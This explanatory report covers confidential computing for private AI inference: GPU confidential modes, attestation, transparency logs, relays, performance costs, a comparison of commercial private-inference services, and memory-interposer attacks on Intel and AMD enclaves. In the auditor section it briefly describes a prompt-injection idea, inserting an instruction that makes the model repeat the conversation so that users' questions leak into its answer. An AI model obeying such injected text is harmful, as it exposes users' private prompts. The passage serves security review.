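Large models need GPUs, and a CPU's memory encryption doesn't extend to a separate chip. Nvidia added a confidential mode to its GPUs with the Hopper generation (including the H100). It kept the mode in the Blackwell generation (including the B200 and B300), and a third version comes with Rubin, according to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

The GPU can't read the confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory, so the two chips exchange data through a staging area called a bounce buffer. When the GPU starts, it sets up secret keys with the driver software inside the virtual machine. The CPU encrypts the patient's tokens under one of these keys and puts them in the bounce buffer, where the operator can see only ciphertext. The GPU copies them into its own protected memory and decrypts them. The results come back the same way. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with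 Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), both chips also count the messages, so an attacker who records and resends one gets an error.

The GPU computes on plaintext, so it can work at full speed. Verma and Drean (2026), of Tinfoil, report in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* that the GPU's memory is also unencrypted. Chrapek and colleagues had written that Blackwell would encrypt it. Whether or not the memory is encrypted, it sits in the same sealed package as the GPU, and Nvidia's threat model excludes attackers sophisticated enough to open and probe that package.

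A firewall in the GPU blocks easier routes. Administrators can normally inspect and control an H100 through a range of about 4.2 million addresses. Gu and colleagues read all of them and found that 7.94% returned a value other than zero or an error with confidential mode off, compared with about 0.02% (1,042 addresses) with it on. Nvidia hasn't published what all of these 1,042 do, so the researchers couldn't rule out that some reveal useful information, and they asked the company to explain.

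The GPU also has to prove its identity. During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into each chip, and the GPU uses a key derived from it to sign a report with up to 64 measurements of its firmware and settings. Software inside the confidential virtual machine can compare the measurements with Nvidia's published list of correct values and check that Nvidia hasn't revoked the GPU's certificate. If the phone has already verified that software, it can rely on the software to reject a GPU that fails these checks. In Biderman and colleagues' prototype, the user's device itself requests both chips' reports.

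The largest models run on several GPUs at once. On Hopper servers, the links between GPUs carry plaintext, so someone with physical access might be able to tap them. Blackwell encrypts these links.

### Two ways to protect an AI chip

Nvidia's design is an example of what Pattern Labs and Anthropic call native support, in which the AI chip itself can isolate data, encrypt it and sign reports. In the simplest form, the phone would encrypt the prompt for the AI chip, and the CPU would pass it on without being able to read it. But the CPU usually has to split the text into tokens first, so Nvidia's customers also need a protected CPU, which decrypts the prompt and encrypts it again for the GPU.

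The alternative is bridging, which attaches an AI chip without these features to a protected CPU. The server's hardware can ensure that only the protected program has access to the chip, or the operator can treat the whole virtual machine, including the chip, as the protected area. This could help a provider that owns many older GPUs, such as Nvidia's A100, which has no confidential mode.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that bridging sends data from the CPU to the AI chip unencrypted, so an attacker who could observe the connection might read the biopsy question. The AI chip also needs other ways to isolate its memory and disable debugging. Bridging can still keep out an administrator who has only remote access, but it protects less well against an operator who can open the server.

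### From a measurement to the program's behaviour

Suppose the phone receives a valid report with a measurement that begins 7c1e. The measurement identifies the software but doesn't show the patient what it does. The software might delete the question after answering or send a copy to an advertiser. Someone has to connect the measurement to code that people can read.

The provider can publish its source code, the version that programmers write and read. But computers run a compiled version, so a provider could publish harmless source code while running something else. A reproducible build lets outsiders detect this. The provider also publishes the exact tools and settings it used to compile the code, so anyone can repeat the process and compare the resulting measurement with the one in the chip's report.

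Getting the same hash from the same code is difficult because ordinary build tools often insert the current time or a folder name into the finished program. Two honest people can therefore compile the same code and get different hashes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also point out that building a protected program often takes several stages, such as compiling the code and then packaging it with the other files it needs, and every stage has to be reproducible.

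A reproducible build also protects an honest provider from compromised build tools. An attacker who breaks into the computer that compiles the software can insert malicious code that never appears in the source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk showing that the vendor of SGX distributed tools for building protected programs through its website over an unencrypted connection. Someone on the network could have replaced them with altered versions. An independent build with clean tools would produce a different program, revealing the tampering.

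If a build isn't reproducible, experts can still examine the compiled program and use software to compare it with the source code, but this takes more skill and leaves more room for mistakes. A provider can also use a program that an independent project maintains and has already checked.

People still have to read the source code, and there may be a lot of it. A protected machine can contain an operating system, the Python language and many code libraries, any of which might have a bug that leaks prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty system and adding only what the model needs. Reviewers are more likely to notice a problem in a smaller program.

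### The public record of releases

Providers update their software often, so the phone can't rely on one fixed measurement. If the provider could privately tell each phone which measurement to accept, it could approve special software for a single patient. A transparency log prevents this by putting every approved release on one public list. Anyone can count and examine the releases, and any removal or change of an old entry can be detected.

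Many transparency logs hash each entry, join the hashes in pairs, hash each pair, and repeat this until one hash remains. Changing any old entry would change that final hash. A phone can also confirm that a release is in the log without downloading the whole log, using a short proof made of hashes. Each additional hash doubles the number of entries the proof can cover, so a log with a million releases needs a proof of only about 20 hashes (2²⁰ is 1,048,576).

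The company that runs the log could still show the patient one list and researchers another. But the two lists would have different final hashes, so independent monitors can catch this by comparing the hashes they received with those the phones received.

A log entry shows only that a release exists, so someone still has to examine the software. Apple, for instance, promised to publish the software behind each entry within 90 days, or sooner if an update became available. Phones may therefore trust a release for some time before outsiders can inspect it.

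### What happens if the operator saves prompts

Suppose the operator adds one line that copies every prompt to an outside disk. The software's measurement, which began with 7c1e, now begins with e902. The operator has a few options, but none would hide the change.

The operator could install the new version without telling anyone. The processor would then put the new version's measurement, e902, in its signed report. The phone would not find that measurement in the log, so it would not send the question. The operator couldn't change e902 back to 7c1e in the report, because that would invalidate the processor's signature.

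The operator could add e902 to the log but publish the old source code, without the extra line. The phone would accept the release, but anyone who compiled the published code would get 7c1e. The mismatch would be public evidence that the operator was running different code.

The operator could also log the release and publish the real code. The phone would accept this too, and the operator would save the patient's question. But the line of code that saves it would be on public record, along with proof that the operator had approved it. The patient would benefit only if someone found the line and reported it, and any questions sent before then would already be on the disk.

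How much this protects the patient depends on which releases the phone accepts. If it accepts any logged release, the patient has a fairly strong guarantee that misconduct will leave evidence. The phone could instead wait until independent reviewers have approved the release. That might keep the bad line of code from ever receiving a question, but it would delay urgent security fixes.

### Hiding who sent the prompt

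The log lists the releases that exist but not which patient used which machine. An attacker who had secretly broken into one protected server might try to send a particular politician's questions there, but would have to recognise which requests were the politician's.

Every internet request carries the sender's IP address, which often reveals a rough location and can link several requests to the same household. A relay run by an independent company hides this address from the provider. The phone encrypts the question so that only the protected machine can read it, then sends it to the relay, which forwards the ciphertext from its own address. The relay company can see the sender's address but can't read the request, while the provider receives the request without that address. This protection fails if the two companies combine their records.

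Apple's version uses a third-party relay, so an attacker trying to steer requests by address would have to break into both the relay and Apple's load balancer. The phone also encrypts each request so that only a few of the available machines can decrypt it. An attacker who controls one machine can therefore read only a small share of all requests and can't easily choose whose.

A provider still needs to know that a request comes from a genuine customer, but an ordinary login would reveal the customer's identity, which the relay is meant to hide. Apple therefore uses single-use credentials based on blind signatures, which let the provider sign a credential without seeing it. In a toy example, the provider publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. It signs a number by raising it to the seventh power and taking the remainder after dividing by 33.

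The phone picks 4 as its ticket and 2 as a random disguise. It sends the provider 4 × 2³, or 32, and the provider returns the signature, which is also 32. The phone divides this by 2 to remove the disguise and gets 16. The provider would have produced the same signature by signing 4 directly, because 4⁷ is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16. Later, the phone presents 4 and 16 through the relay. The provider can check the signature because 16³ is 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4. But it can't connect the ticket with the customer, because a different ticket with a different disguise could also have appeared as 32. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long.

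A relay doesn't remove identifying details from the question. If the patient's name is in the photographed report, the protected software receives it. Someone who can watch both sides of the relay may also be able to match a request to its sender by its size and timing.

### How much slower the model runs

Protected hardware slows a model down far less than encrypted computation does. Its slowdown is usually small enough to express as a percentage, compared with a factor of about 70 for Bel-0, although results vary widely between tests.

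| Test | GPU | Model size (weights) | Requests at once | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | H100 | 3 billion | 4–16 | 28.5% |
| Biderman and colleagues | H100 | 8 billion | 4–16 | 4.6% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 7 billion | Varied | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 7 billion | 10 new requests per second | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 30 billion | 5 new requests per second | 17% |
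| Asad and Grunseid, standard software | B200 | 8 billion | 16–64 | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid, adapted software | B200 | 72 billion | 1–32 | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid, adapted software | Eight B200s | 229 billion | 32 | About 3% |
| Nvidia | B300 | 397 billion | 4–256 | 1–7.5% |

The figures for Wang and colleagues come from Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They reported gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% relative to the slower, confidential speed, but the table gives the gaps relative to the normal speed, as most of the other tests do. The B200 results are from Asad and Grunseid (2026), *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, and the B300 results are from Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*.

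Almost all the slowdown from confidential mode comes from communication between chips. Verma and Drean write that "GPU math is free." The CPU has to send the GPU a stream of commands, and confidential mode makes each one slower. On a B200, Asad and Grunseid found that sending a command took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. A model with nine billion weights, serving eight users, needed about 185 commands for each step, which produced one token per user. At an extra 12.25 microseconds each, those commands should add 2.27 milliseconds per step. The measured time rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79.

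This explains why the slowdown is often proportionally larger for small models. An extra 2.27 milliseconds is a large share of a 4.51-millisecond step but a small share of a 50-millisecond one. Software can also bundle many commands into one, which in a simplified test reduced the time per step in confidential mode from 2.41 times the normal time to 1.04 times.

Another delay occurs after each token, when the CPU has to read it from the GPU. The CPU normally does this in the background while preparing the next step. In confidential mode, standard software may stop and wait instead, which leaves the GPU idle. Adapted software moves the wait to a separate part of the program. Verma and Drean found that the delay between tokens grew by from about 1% with adapted software to over 100% with standard software serving few users.

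These two delays may also explain why studies disagree about the effect of batch size, the number of requests a GPU handles together. Chrapek and colleagues found that the slowdown shrank as batches grew, and *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same on an H200 with a model of eight billion weights. But Biderman and colleagues found that the slowdown grew considerably at batch sizes of 32 and above. The fixed delay in sending commands matters less in a large batch, but the wait after each token doesn't necessarily shrink. In Asad and Grunseid's test with standard software, the slowdown rose from 34% with 16 requests to 39% with 64.

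A model's total size can be misleading too. Biderman and colleagues measured a loss of only 0.3% with a model of 32 billion weights, while Wang and colleagues measured a loss of 17% with one of 30 billion. The second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, uses only about three billion of its weights for each token. It therefore does roughly as much arithmetic as a small model, which is probably why it slows down as much as one.

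The length of the answer also matters when several GPUs share the work. They exchange a lot of data over encrypted links while reading the prompt, and a longer answer spreads the resulting delay over more tokens. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid's 229-billion-weight model lost 14.4% of its speed with 256-token answers but about 3% with 2,048-token answers. A short explanation of "atypical cells" for a patient would be closer to the 256-token case. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the 3% loss on the longer answers and reduced the normal speed only slightly.

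Nvidia, Tinfoil and Confidential.ai, which employs Asad and Grunseid, all have a commercial interest in confidential computing, though Tinfoil published some of the worst performance figures. Nvidia promises 98% of normal performance in its headline, but its own tests ranged from 92.5% to 99%. The results were mostly better with 8,192-token prompts than with 1,024-token prompts.

Most patients would barely notice such differences. In Wang and colleagues' test with the 30-billion-weight model, each user received 50.2 tokens a second normally and 43.9 in confidential mode, so a 500-token answer would take 11.4 seconds instead of 10. The effect on the provider would be more noticeable, because it would need extra GPUs to serve the same number of people. Wang and colleagues suggest planning for 15% to 25% more capacity on similar systems.

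A provider with a small model and few users might not need the GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama 2 models on Intel CPUs and found that the protection usually reduced throughput by less than 10% when the model fitted on one processor. For small batches, the confidential H100 could cost up to twice as much per token as the CPU. The GPU became more cost-effective as batches or prompts grew.

Newer hardware could remove much of the remaining delay. A standard called TDISP lets a GPU exchange data directly with a confidential virtual machine, without the bounce buffer, over a connection encrypted in hardware. Blackwell GPUs can support TDISP, but the CPU and software must support it too, and Asad and Grunseid's test system did not yet have that support in June 2026.

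## Which AI services offer verifiable privacy, and what can a user check?

Several companies already answer prompts inside protected hardware, but they let outsiders check very different amounts of it. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay from December 2025, Apple, Google and Meta all had such systems in production by then. Confer and Brave offer smaller ones, Cohere sells one to businesses, and OpenAI started a pilot in November 2026. The same five tests apply to each:

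- Can outsiders read the server's source code, or only its binaries (the compiled programs)?
- Does the user's device automatically refuse a server whose software isn't in a public log?
- Does the service hide who sent the prompt?
- Does it store anything, and if so, who has the key?
- Who outside the company has checked it?

A service that passes one test can still provide little protection if it fails the others. For example, open code doesn't protect a patient whose phone never checks that the server is running that code.

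### Apple Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for its phones and computers to handle by themselves. The original servers use Apple's own chips. The design has five requirements, which Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* repeated unchanged in June 2026.

"Stateless computation" means a server uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards, not even in a debugging log. "Enforceable guarantees" means the technology itself must impose the limits, so privacy can't depend on something like a load balancer working correctly. "No privileged runtime access" rules out the emergency logins that engineers use on ordinary servers. "Non-targetability" means an attacker can't go after one person's requests without trying to compromise the whole system. The last requirement, "verifiable transparency", is that outside researchers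 can check the other four.

Apple does well on most of the tests. Its devices automatically refuse servers running unlogged software, and an outside relay hides the sender's address. The servers store no conversations. Each restart discards the disks' encryption key and creates a new random one, so anything a program left behind becomes unreadable.

Apple is weaker on source code because it publishes the binaries for every release but the source for only some components. Researchers often have to work out what a program does from its compiled form. To make this easier, Apple offers a virtual research environment that runs on an ordinary Mac. Researchers can list the logged releases, download one, start it in a virtual machine and send it test prompts. They can also attach debugging tools to see what the software does with a prompt, for example whether it writes any of the text to disk.

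The virtual machine has no physical server hardware, so it can't show whether someone has tampered with a chip in a data centre. But it works well for finding software bugs, and Apple pays people who find them. Neowin's *Apple is expanding Private Cloud Compute beyond its own data centers* (2026) puts the top reward at $1 million. Apple originally offered that amount only for an attack that let an outsider run any code with any permissions on a server. It offered $100,000 for getting a server to run unattested code and $50,000 for finding an accidental data disclosure caused by a configuration error.

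### Apple's servers in Google's data centres

In June 2026 Apple announced that it would also run Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud for its most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and using other software on the user's behalf. Apple's own models, built with technology from Google's Gemini family, run there on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, alongside Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip.

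This was a severe test of the design because another company, whose main business is advertising, now owns the machines that process Apple users' questions. Apple had previously controlled the chip, the operating system and the building.

Apple says it uses more than confidential computing to keep Google out. The host software that runs an ordinary confidential virtual machine can be secret, because the hardware is supposed to protect the virtual machine from it. Apple counts the host software and firmware as part of the trusted computing base, and applies the same rules on publication and administrator access to them as to the rest of it. If the hardware's isolation failed, an attacker would still have to get past host software that researchers can inspect.

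Apple also requires evidence from two independent manufacturers for any component that could leak user data if an attacker took it over. On most services, a criminal who stole one manufacturer's signing key could forge a convincing attestation report for a fake server. On Apple's, the criminal would also need to forge the other manufacturer's evidence. A public-style ledger lists every Google Cloud machine in the system. Apple can add entries but can't quietly remove them, which makes it harder to include a tampered-with machine unnoticed.

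Inside each server, Apple limits the damage a software bug could do. A separate process reads incoming network data first, because attackers often exploit bugs with malformed messages. The software that runs the model restarts frequently, so malicious code that got into it wouldn't last long. The private keys are in a different confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input, so an intruder who took over the model software still couldn't copy them.

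*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes the platform as a joint effort by Google and Apple. But Apple controls which software its devices accept, so if Google installed its own version of the software on these machines, an iPhone would not send them a question.

As of June, Apple had only promised some of this. It said the Google Cloud version would reach its full set of protections gradually over a summer preview, that it would publish all the binaries, and that researchers would get access to live servers in a special research mode. That access would let researchers test the real Nvidia and Intel hardware, which they can't do with the virtual machine. Apple planned to release the updated security guide and details of the research programme later in the year.

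### Meta and Google

Meta built Private Processing so that WhatsApp users could use AI features, such as summaries of unread messages, without letting Meta read the messages. Like Apple's devices, the phone uses anonymous credentials and an outside relay, and it checks the server's attestation against a log, but another company keeps Meta's log. The server deletes the messages after answering. Meta's design provides for researchers to examine the binaries, and an outside security firm has audited the system.

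On 13 May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, which uses the same approach for conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* calls it the most significant structural change in consumer chatbot privacy in two years. That seems fair, mainly because so many people can use it. Apple's service works only on Apple devices, whereas WhatsApp runs on nearly any smartphone and has billions of users.

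The two Meta features raise different privacy questions. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026), an Electronic Frontier Foundation article, starts from the assumption that a secure messaging conversation is private to the people in it. A patient who asks Incognito Chat about a biopsy reveals only their own information. But if the patient tells a family group about the biopsy, a cousin could ask for a summary, which would send the patient's message to a server. The patient didn't choose to send it there, although the hardware may keep Meta from reading it.

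Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run Gemini models for features on its Pixel phones, such as summaries of voice recordings. As with Apple's service, the phone checks the server before sending data, relays hide the phone's IP address, and Google says the server discards the data after answering. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system for Google in 2025.

But outsiders can check much less for themselves. *OpenPcc* concluded in June 2026 that Google's guarantees were "difficult to verify" because the code was closed and there were no binaries to inspect. The phone's check could still stop a rogue administrator from substituting different software, but researchers have to rely on Google and on NCC Group's review of an earlier version to learn what the approved software does. Google hosts Apple's system, which is more open, so it evidently knows how to run one.

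### Confer and Brave's Leo

Confer, Moxie Marlinspike's encrypted assistant, publishes the source code for its protected servers, so outsiders can rebuild the software and compare its measurement with the servers'. The app accepts only servers whose measurement matches a release in a transparency log. Confer does at least as well as Apple on both tests, and Apple publishes less of its code.

Confer also stores a chat history that it can't read. The user signs in with a passkey, a credential that the phone or computer unlocks with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. The passkey produces a secret value that never goes to Confer, and the app turns that value into an encryption key, so Confer stores only ciphertext. The user can open the history on a laptop if the passkey is available there, but Confer can't recover it for someone who has lost every copy of the passkey.

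As with Proton's Lumo, the user's key protects only the stored history. Users also sign in to an account, so Confer may know who is using the service even though it can't read what they ask.

Brave, which makes a privacy-focused web browser, offers verifiable privacy for one of the models in its assistant, Leo. It first tested this in November 2025 with the model DeepSeek V3.1. Brave's *Verifiable Privacy and Transparency* describes that version as limited to Nightly, the company's testing channel, and lists end-to-end verification as work to finish before a wider release. Until then, users had to rely partly on Brave to check the server for them.

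On 15 October 2026 Brave released the finished version, which runs the open-weight model GLM 5.3 Flash on Nvidia hardware. Another company, NEAR AI, operates the servers. According to *Brave Browser AI Leo Gets End-to-end Encrypted Chat*, which reproduces Brave's announcement, a server must pass attestation before any prompt leaves the browser. The browser then encrypts the prompt with Oblivious HTTP, a standard for sending a request through a relay that can't read it. The request travels through Brave's gateway, whose code is public, so NEAR AI doesn't receive the user's internet address.

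Brave runs the gateway, so it receives the address, but it receives the question only in encrypted form. Someone would need both Brave's connection records and a way into NEAR AI's protected machine to connect a name with a biopsy question. Brave also makes the browser, which handles the question before encrypting it. The browser's code is open too, so researchers can look for a version that leaks.

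Brave calls the arrangement end-to-end encryption, although Proton avoids that term for a very similar arrangement. A user who knows the term from Signal may expect a stronger guarantee than Brave's Leo assistant gives.

### Cohere and OpenAI

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, offers Model Vault, a hosted installation reserved for one customer. Since September 2026, it has offered a version that encrypts data even during processing. It is unclear whether the customer's software checks attestation for every request or only when it first connects.

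The difference could matter a great deal if a hospital's software checks a server in the morning and Cohere replaces that server at noon. If the software encrypts every request to the key from the morning's attestation report, the new server can't read anything until it passes its own check. If the software just relies on the morning's check and keeps sending requests to the same web address, patients' data sent that afternoon doesn't have this protection. A hospital considering Model Vault should therefore ask which key its software encrypts to and what happens when that key changes.

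OpenAI introduced its much newer version, Private Inference, at its developer conference on 29 September 2026, and Sam Altman announced on 25 November that a small group of business customers had begun testing it. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that OpenAI's product page lists it as an alpha, or early test version, with a preview for the API. Interested companies can register through a form. On the page, OpenAI promises "strict, verifiable controls" and confidential computing but gives no price, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (凤凰网, 2026).

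Customers are supposed to be able to verify that their prompts go to what OpenAI calls attested confidential environments. But attestation is of little use unless someone has examined the attested software, and OpenAI has not announced a public release of the server's code or binaries, a transparency log, or an outside audit of the service. Pilot customers may have received more under confidentiality agreements, which would let them check the service, but the public still can't.

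The Private Intelligence package pairs Private Inference with a system that combines zero data retention and automated safety checks. Private Inference is meant to protect content while the model processes it, which zero data retention does not do. A diagram in OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* shows the safety checks using encrypted storage that the customer controls, so the package can involve stored data even though OpenAI itself retains none of the content.

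### How the services compare

The table is based on each company's published design or announcement. "Not public" means the company has not announced the information, though its customers may know more.

| Service | Server software outsiders can inspect | Device refuses unapproved software | Sender hidden | Stored content | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Binaries and some source code; binaries promised for Google Cloud | Yes, if it isn't in the log | Yes, by an outside relay | None after the answer | Independent researchers, with rewards up to $1 million |
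| Meta Private Processing | Binaries, for researchers | Yes, if it isn't in the log | Yes, by an outside relay | None after the answer | Security firm's audit |
| Google Private AI Compute | None, as of June 2026 | Yes, but outsiders can't inspect what it approves | Yes, by relays | None after the answer | Security firm's review in 2025 |
| Confer | Source code | Yes, if it isn't in the log | Users sign in to an account | History, under the user's key | Anyone can rebuild the code |
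| Brave's Leo, GLM model only | Source code | Yes, if attestation fails | From NEAR AI, but not from Brave | None, by Brave's promise | Volunteers; professional audit of one component |
| Cohere Model Vault, encrypted version | Not public | Unclear for each request | Cohere knows the business customer | Not public | Not public |
| OpenAI Private Inference | Not public | Not public | OpenAI knows the business customer | Safety data in storage the customer controls | Not public |

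Apple has the strongest overall record because it combines automatic checks with a relay that hides the sender, and it pays outsiders to look for flaws. Confer and Brave are more open about their code, but probably fewer experts have read it. Hiding the sender matters less for the business services from Cohere and OpenAI, since these providers have to know which company to bill, and a hospital can leave its patients' names out of the account details.

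### What the user has to do

Users can usually check nothing themselves, because their device does the checking. If a patient asks an iPhone to summarise a biopsy report and the task is too large for the phone, the phone finds suitable servers, checks the evidence they provide and encrypts the report for those that pass. The patient sees only the summary. If no server passed, the request would fail, and the patient might mistake this for an ordinary network error.

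This is how it should work, because hardly any patients would compare a 64-character measurement by hand before asking a medical question. But it also means that a patient can't tell from the screen whether the check was done carefully or not done at all, since a padlock icon or the word "private" could appear either way.

The patient has to make sure the protected service is answering. In WhatsApp, this means opening Incognito Chat instead of an ordinary chat with Meta AI. In Leo, it means choosing the GLM model, since the announcement doesn't cover the other models in the menu. A patient who switches to another model mid-conversation could lose the protection for the rest of it.

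Apple also lets users export a report of the requests their device has sent to Private Cloud Compute. A patient could use it to check whether the biopsy question left the phone. The report can't show what happened on the server, so the patient depends on researchers to check that.

A business that uses an API has more work to do, because its programmers have to include the attestation check in their own software, or use a library that does, and make sure that a failed check stops the request. The answers look the same when the check is off, so a programmer who turns it off to fix an urgent fault and forgets to turn it back on might not notice.

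### What an outside auditor can establish

An auditor can confirm which software a server reported, match it to public source code if the build is reproducible, and use a transparency log to check later which releases the provider approved. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes the auditor's remaining work as looking for gaps, such as a setting the machine's operator could change without altering the attestation.

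A weakness in these systems is easy to miss. Venice, a company that resells access to protected models, encrypts the user's prompt for the protected machine. To encrypt its answer, the machine needs a key from the user's device. That key travels outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's own server rewrites the unencrypted part every time. A researcher known as KTibow pointed out that an insider at Venice could substitute another key and read the answer. KTibow also warned that someone could insert an instruction to repeat everything said so far, which would put the user's questions into the answer too.

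Miller reports that four volunteer reviews since March had looked at the same code and missed this flaw. One of the four was Miller's own. The attestation was accurate throughout, because the protected machine was running exactly the software it was supposed to run. (Brave's Leo uses Oblivious HTTP, which sets up the key for the answer inside the encrypted request, so a relay can't replace it this way.)

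NEAR AI, Brave's partner, runs its models with an open-source program called SGLang, which has a control function that can turn incoming data into running code. Operators are meant to protect this function with a password, but NEAR AI never set one. Between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker got in through a second bug, in NEAR AI's own software, and ran malicious code inside the protected environment.

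Teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had come close to preventing the attack. It had reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's releases since July. It noted the missing password in August, and in September it noted that only one piece of software stood between the control function and the internet. But it didn't realise that the function could run code or that that software had a security hole. Teemoon wrote that its audits "recorded the open door" and missed both steps of the attack.

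The configuration file that lacked a password was public and was for GLM 5.3 Flash, the model that Leo uses. A user's browser probably couldn't have detected the intrusion from the attestation report, because the processor measures the software at startup and the attacker broke in later. Apple's frequent restarts and separate virtual machine for keys are meant to contain this kind of attack, though they wouldn't necessarily protect a question that was in memory during the attack.

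Auditors also can't help customers whose software skips the check. In the autumn of 2026, the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to various AI providers and watched for attempts to use them. This is one of the few ways an outsider can detect that someone is covertly reading prompts, although it works only if the reader tries to use the secrets. After Moore's findings, OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers, disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only in protected hardware.

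According to Miller, the breached Phala server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and the attacker also got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected area. Developer Steve Phillips had reported similar problems at Phala before. A client that required a valid attestation for the right software should have blocked prompts to a server in that mode. A customer who asked only whether Phala used confidential computing would not have learned of the problem, because Phala did have the hardware.

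Smaller services may improve as more people examine them, but few people are paid to do so. Miller found only one professional audit of the software behind NEAR AI, Phala and Venice, a 2025 audit by the firm zkSecurity of a shared component called dstack. Miller also knew of no private inference provider in this group whose service was covered by a bug bounty. Apple, by contrast, offers large rewards to researchers who find serious flaws in its system.

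### Whether the strongest models are covered

The most capable models mostly aren't available with verifiable privacy. Confer and Leo use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on protected hardware without the developer's help. The most capable models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed, so only those companies, or partners they trust with the weights, can offer them on protected hardware.

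As of early December 2026, Anthropic has not announced a service that lets customers use its strongest Claude models and check the server through attestation. Its paper with Pattern Labs explains many of the parts such a service would need, but *OpenPcc* describes that paper as a high-level overview without a system that others could deploy. Anthropic's newer arrangement leaves monitored data in the customer's own cloud account, but the customer cannot check who can read the prompt while Claude is answering.

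Google has not announced attested access to its strongest models in the ordinary Gemini app or API either. Private AI Compute runs Gemini models, but only for certain phone features, and outsiders can't inspect it. The model Apple runs on Google Cloud servers may come closest to being a leading model with publicly checkable privacy, since Apple built it with Gemini technology. Apple users can reach it only through Apple's own features, and they can't choose to use the latest Gemini model with Apple's protections.

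OpenAI's pilot is therefore the main exception. Faisal reports that it lets customers use the company's most powerful models, so they would no longer have to choose between a private model and the best one. But the pilot is open to only a few businesses, and a patient with a personal ChatGPT account can't use it.

Miller estimates that protected services process at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens that pass through OpenRouter each day, or about 125 billion. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers, and the figure leaves out Apple, Meta and Google, so the share for ordinary consumers could be quite different. Shekar, who leads OpenAI's work on Private Inference, has called the pilot a step toward "private intelligence for everyone". OpenAI says it is adding computing capacity for a much wider release but has not said when that will happen.

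## How have the hardware protections been broken?

Services such as Meta's and Confer's can keep prompts private only if the chips in their servers keep the operator out. Researchers have repeatedly got past the protections on Intel and AMD chips, in some cases with cheap parts and a few minutes of physical access to the server. Other failures came from mistakes in how a company put its service together, or from information that leaks despite the encryption.

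### Attacks on server memory

A server's memory comes on removable modules that plug into slots near the processor. An attacker who copies a module's contents gets ciphertext, but one who fits an interposer, a small circuit board, between a module and its slot can watch or interfere with the data that passes through.

Researchers have published four notable attacks of this kind since 2025. Each requires physical access to the server and control of its ordinary software, both of which a cloud operator already has. The details in the table come from KU Leuven, the Belgian university behind Battering RAM; SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*; *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026); and *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). DDR5 is a newer type of server memory than DDR4.

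| Attack | Cost of parts | Hardware affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap, 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 | An attestation key |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | An Intel attestation key, and signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |
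| DDRop, 2026 | $159 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | On TDX, plaintext memory and forged measurements |

WireTap and TEE.fail work because the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If "yes" at one address always becomes 8f and "no" always becomes 21, an observer who works out which is which can read every later answer at that address without the encryption key.

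Chuang and colleagues used this to steal a key. Each time Intel's software signs an attestation report, it picks a new secret number, which determines which entries it looks up in a table in memory. By recognising the ciphertext of each entry, they could reconstruct the secret number from a single signature and calculate the signing key from it. The WireTap attack had extracted its key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

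AMD's newest processors have a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, because earlier attacks had exploited the hypervisor's access to it. The feature doesn't protect against an interposer, which intercepts the ciphertext on its way to the memory module.

Battering RAM and DDRop exploit a different weakness, which is that the processor can't verify that the data it reads back is the latest version, so old ciphertext still decrypts correctly. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally while the server starts up and passes its checks. Its creators told The Hacker News (2025) that "with just a flip of a switch" it then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls.

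DDR5's design makes that trick impractical, so DDRop discards new data instead. The processor continues as if it had updated the memory, but the old contents are still there. De Meulemeester and colleagues used this to take control of the tables that set which parts of a TDX server's memory each virtual machine can reach.

With that control, they could defeat the check that the patient's phone relies on. In the earlier example, the processor's signature kept a dishonest operator from changing the measurement e902 back to 7c1e. DDRop lets the operator change the measurement before the processor signs it. The processor then signs a valid report containing 7c1e, and the phone sends the patient's question to software that saves it.

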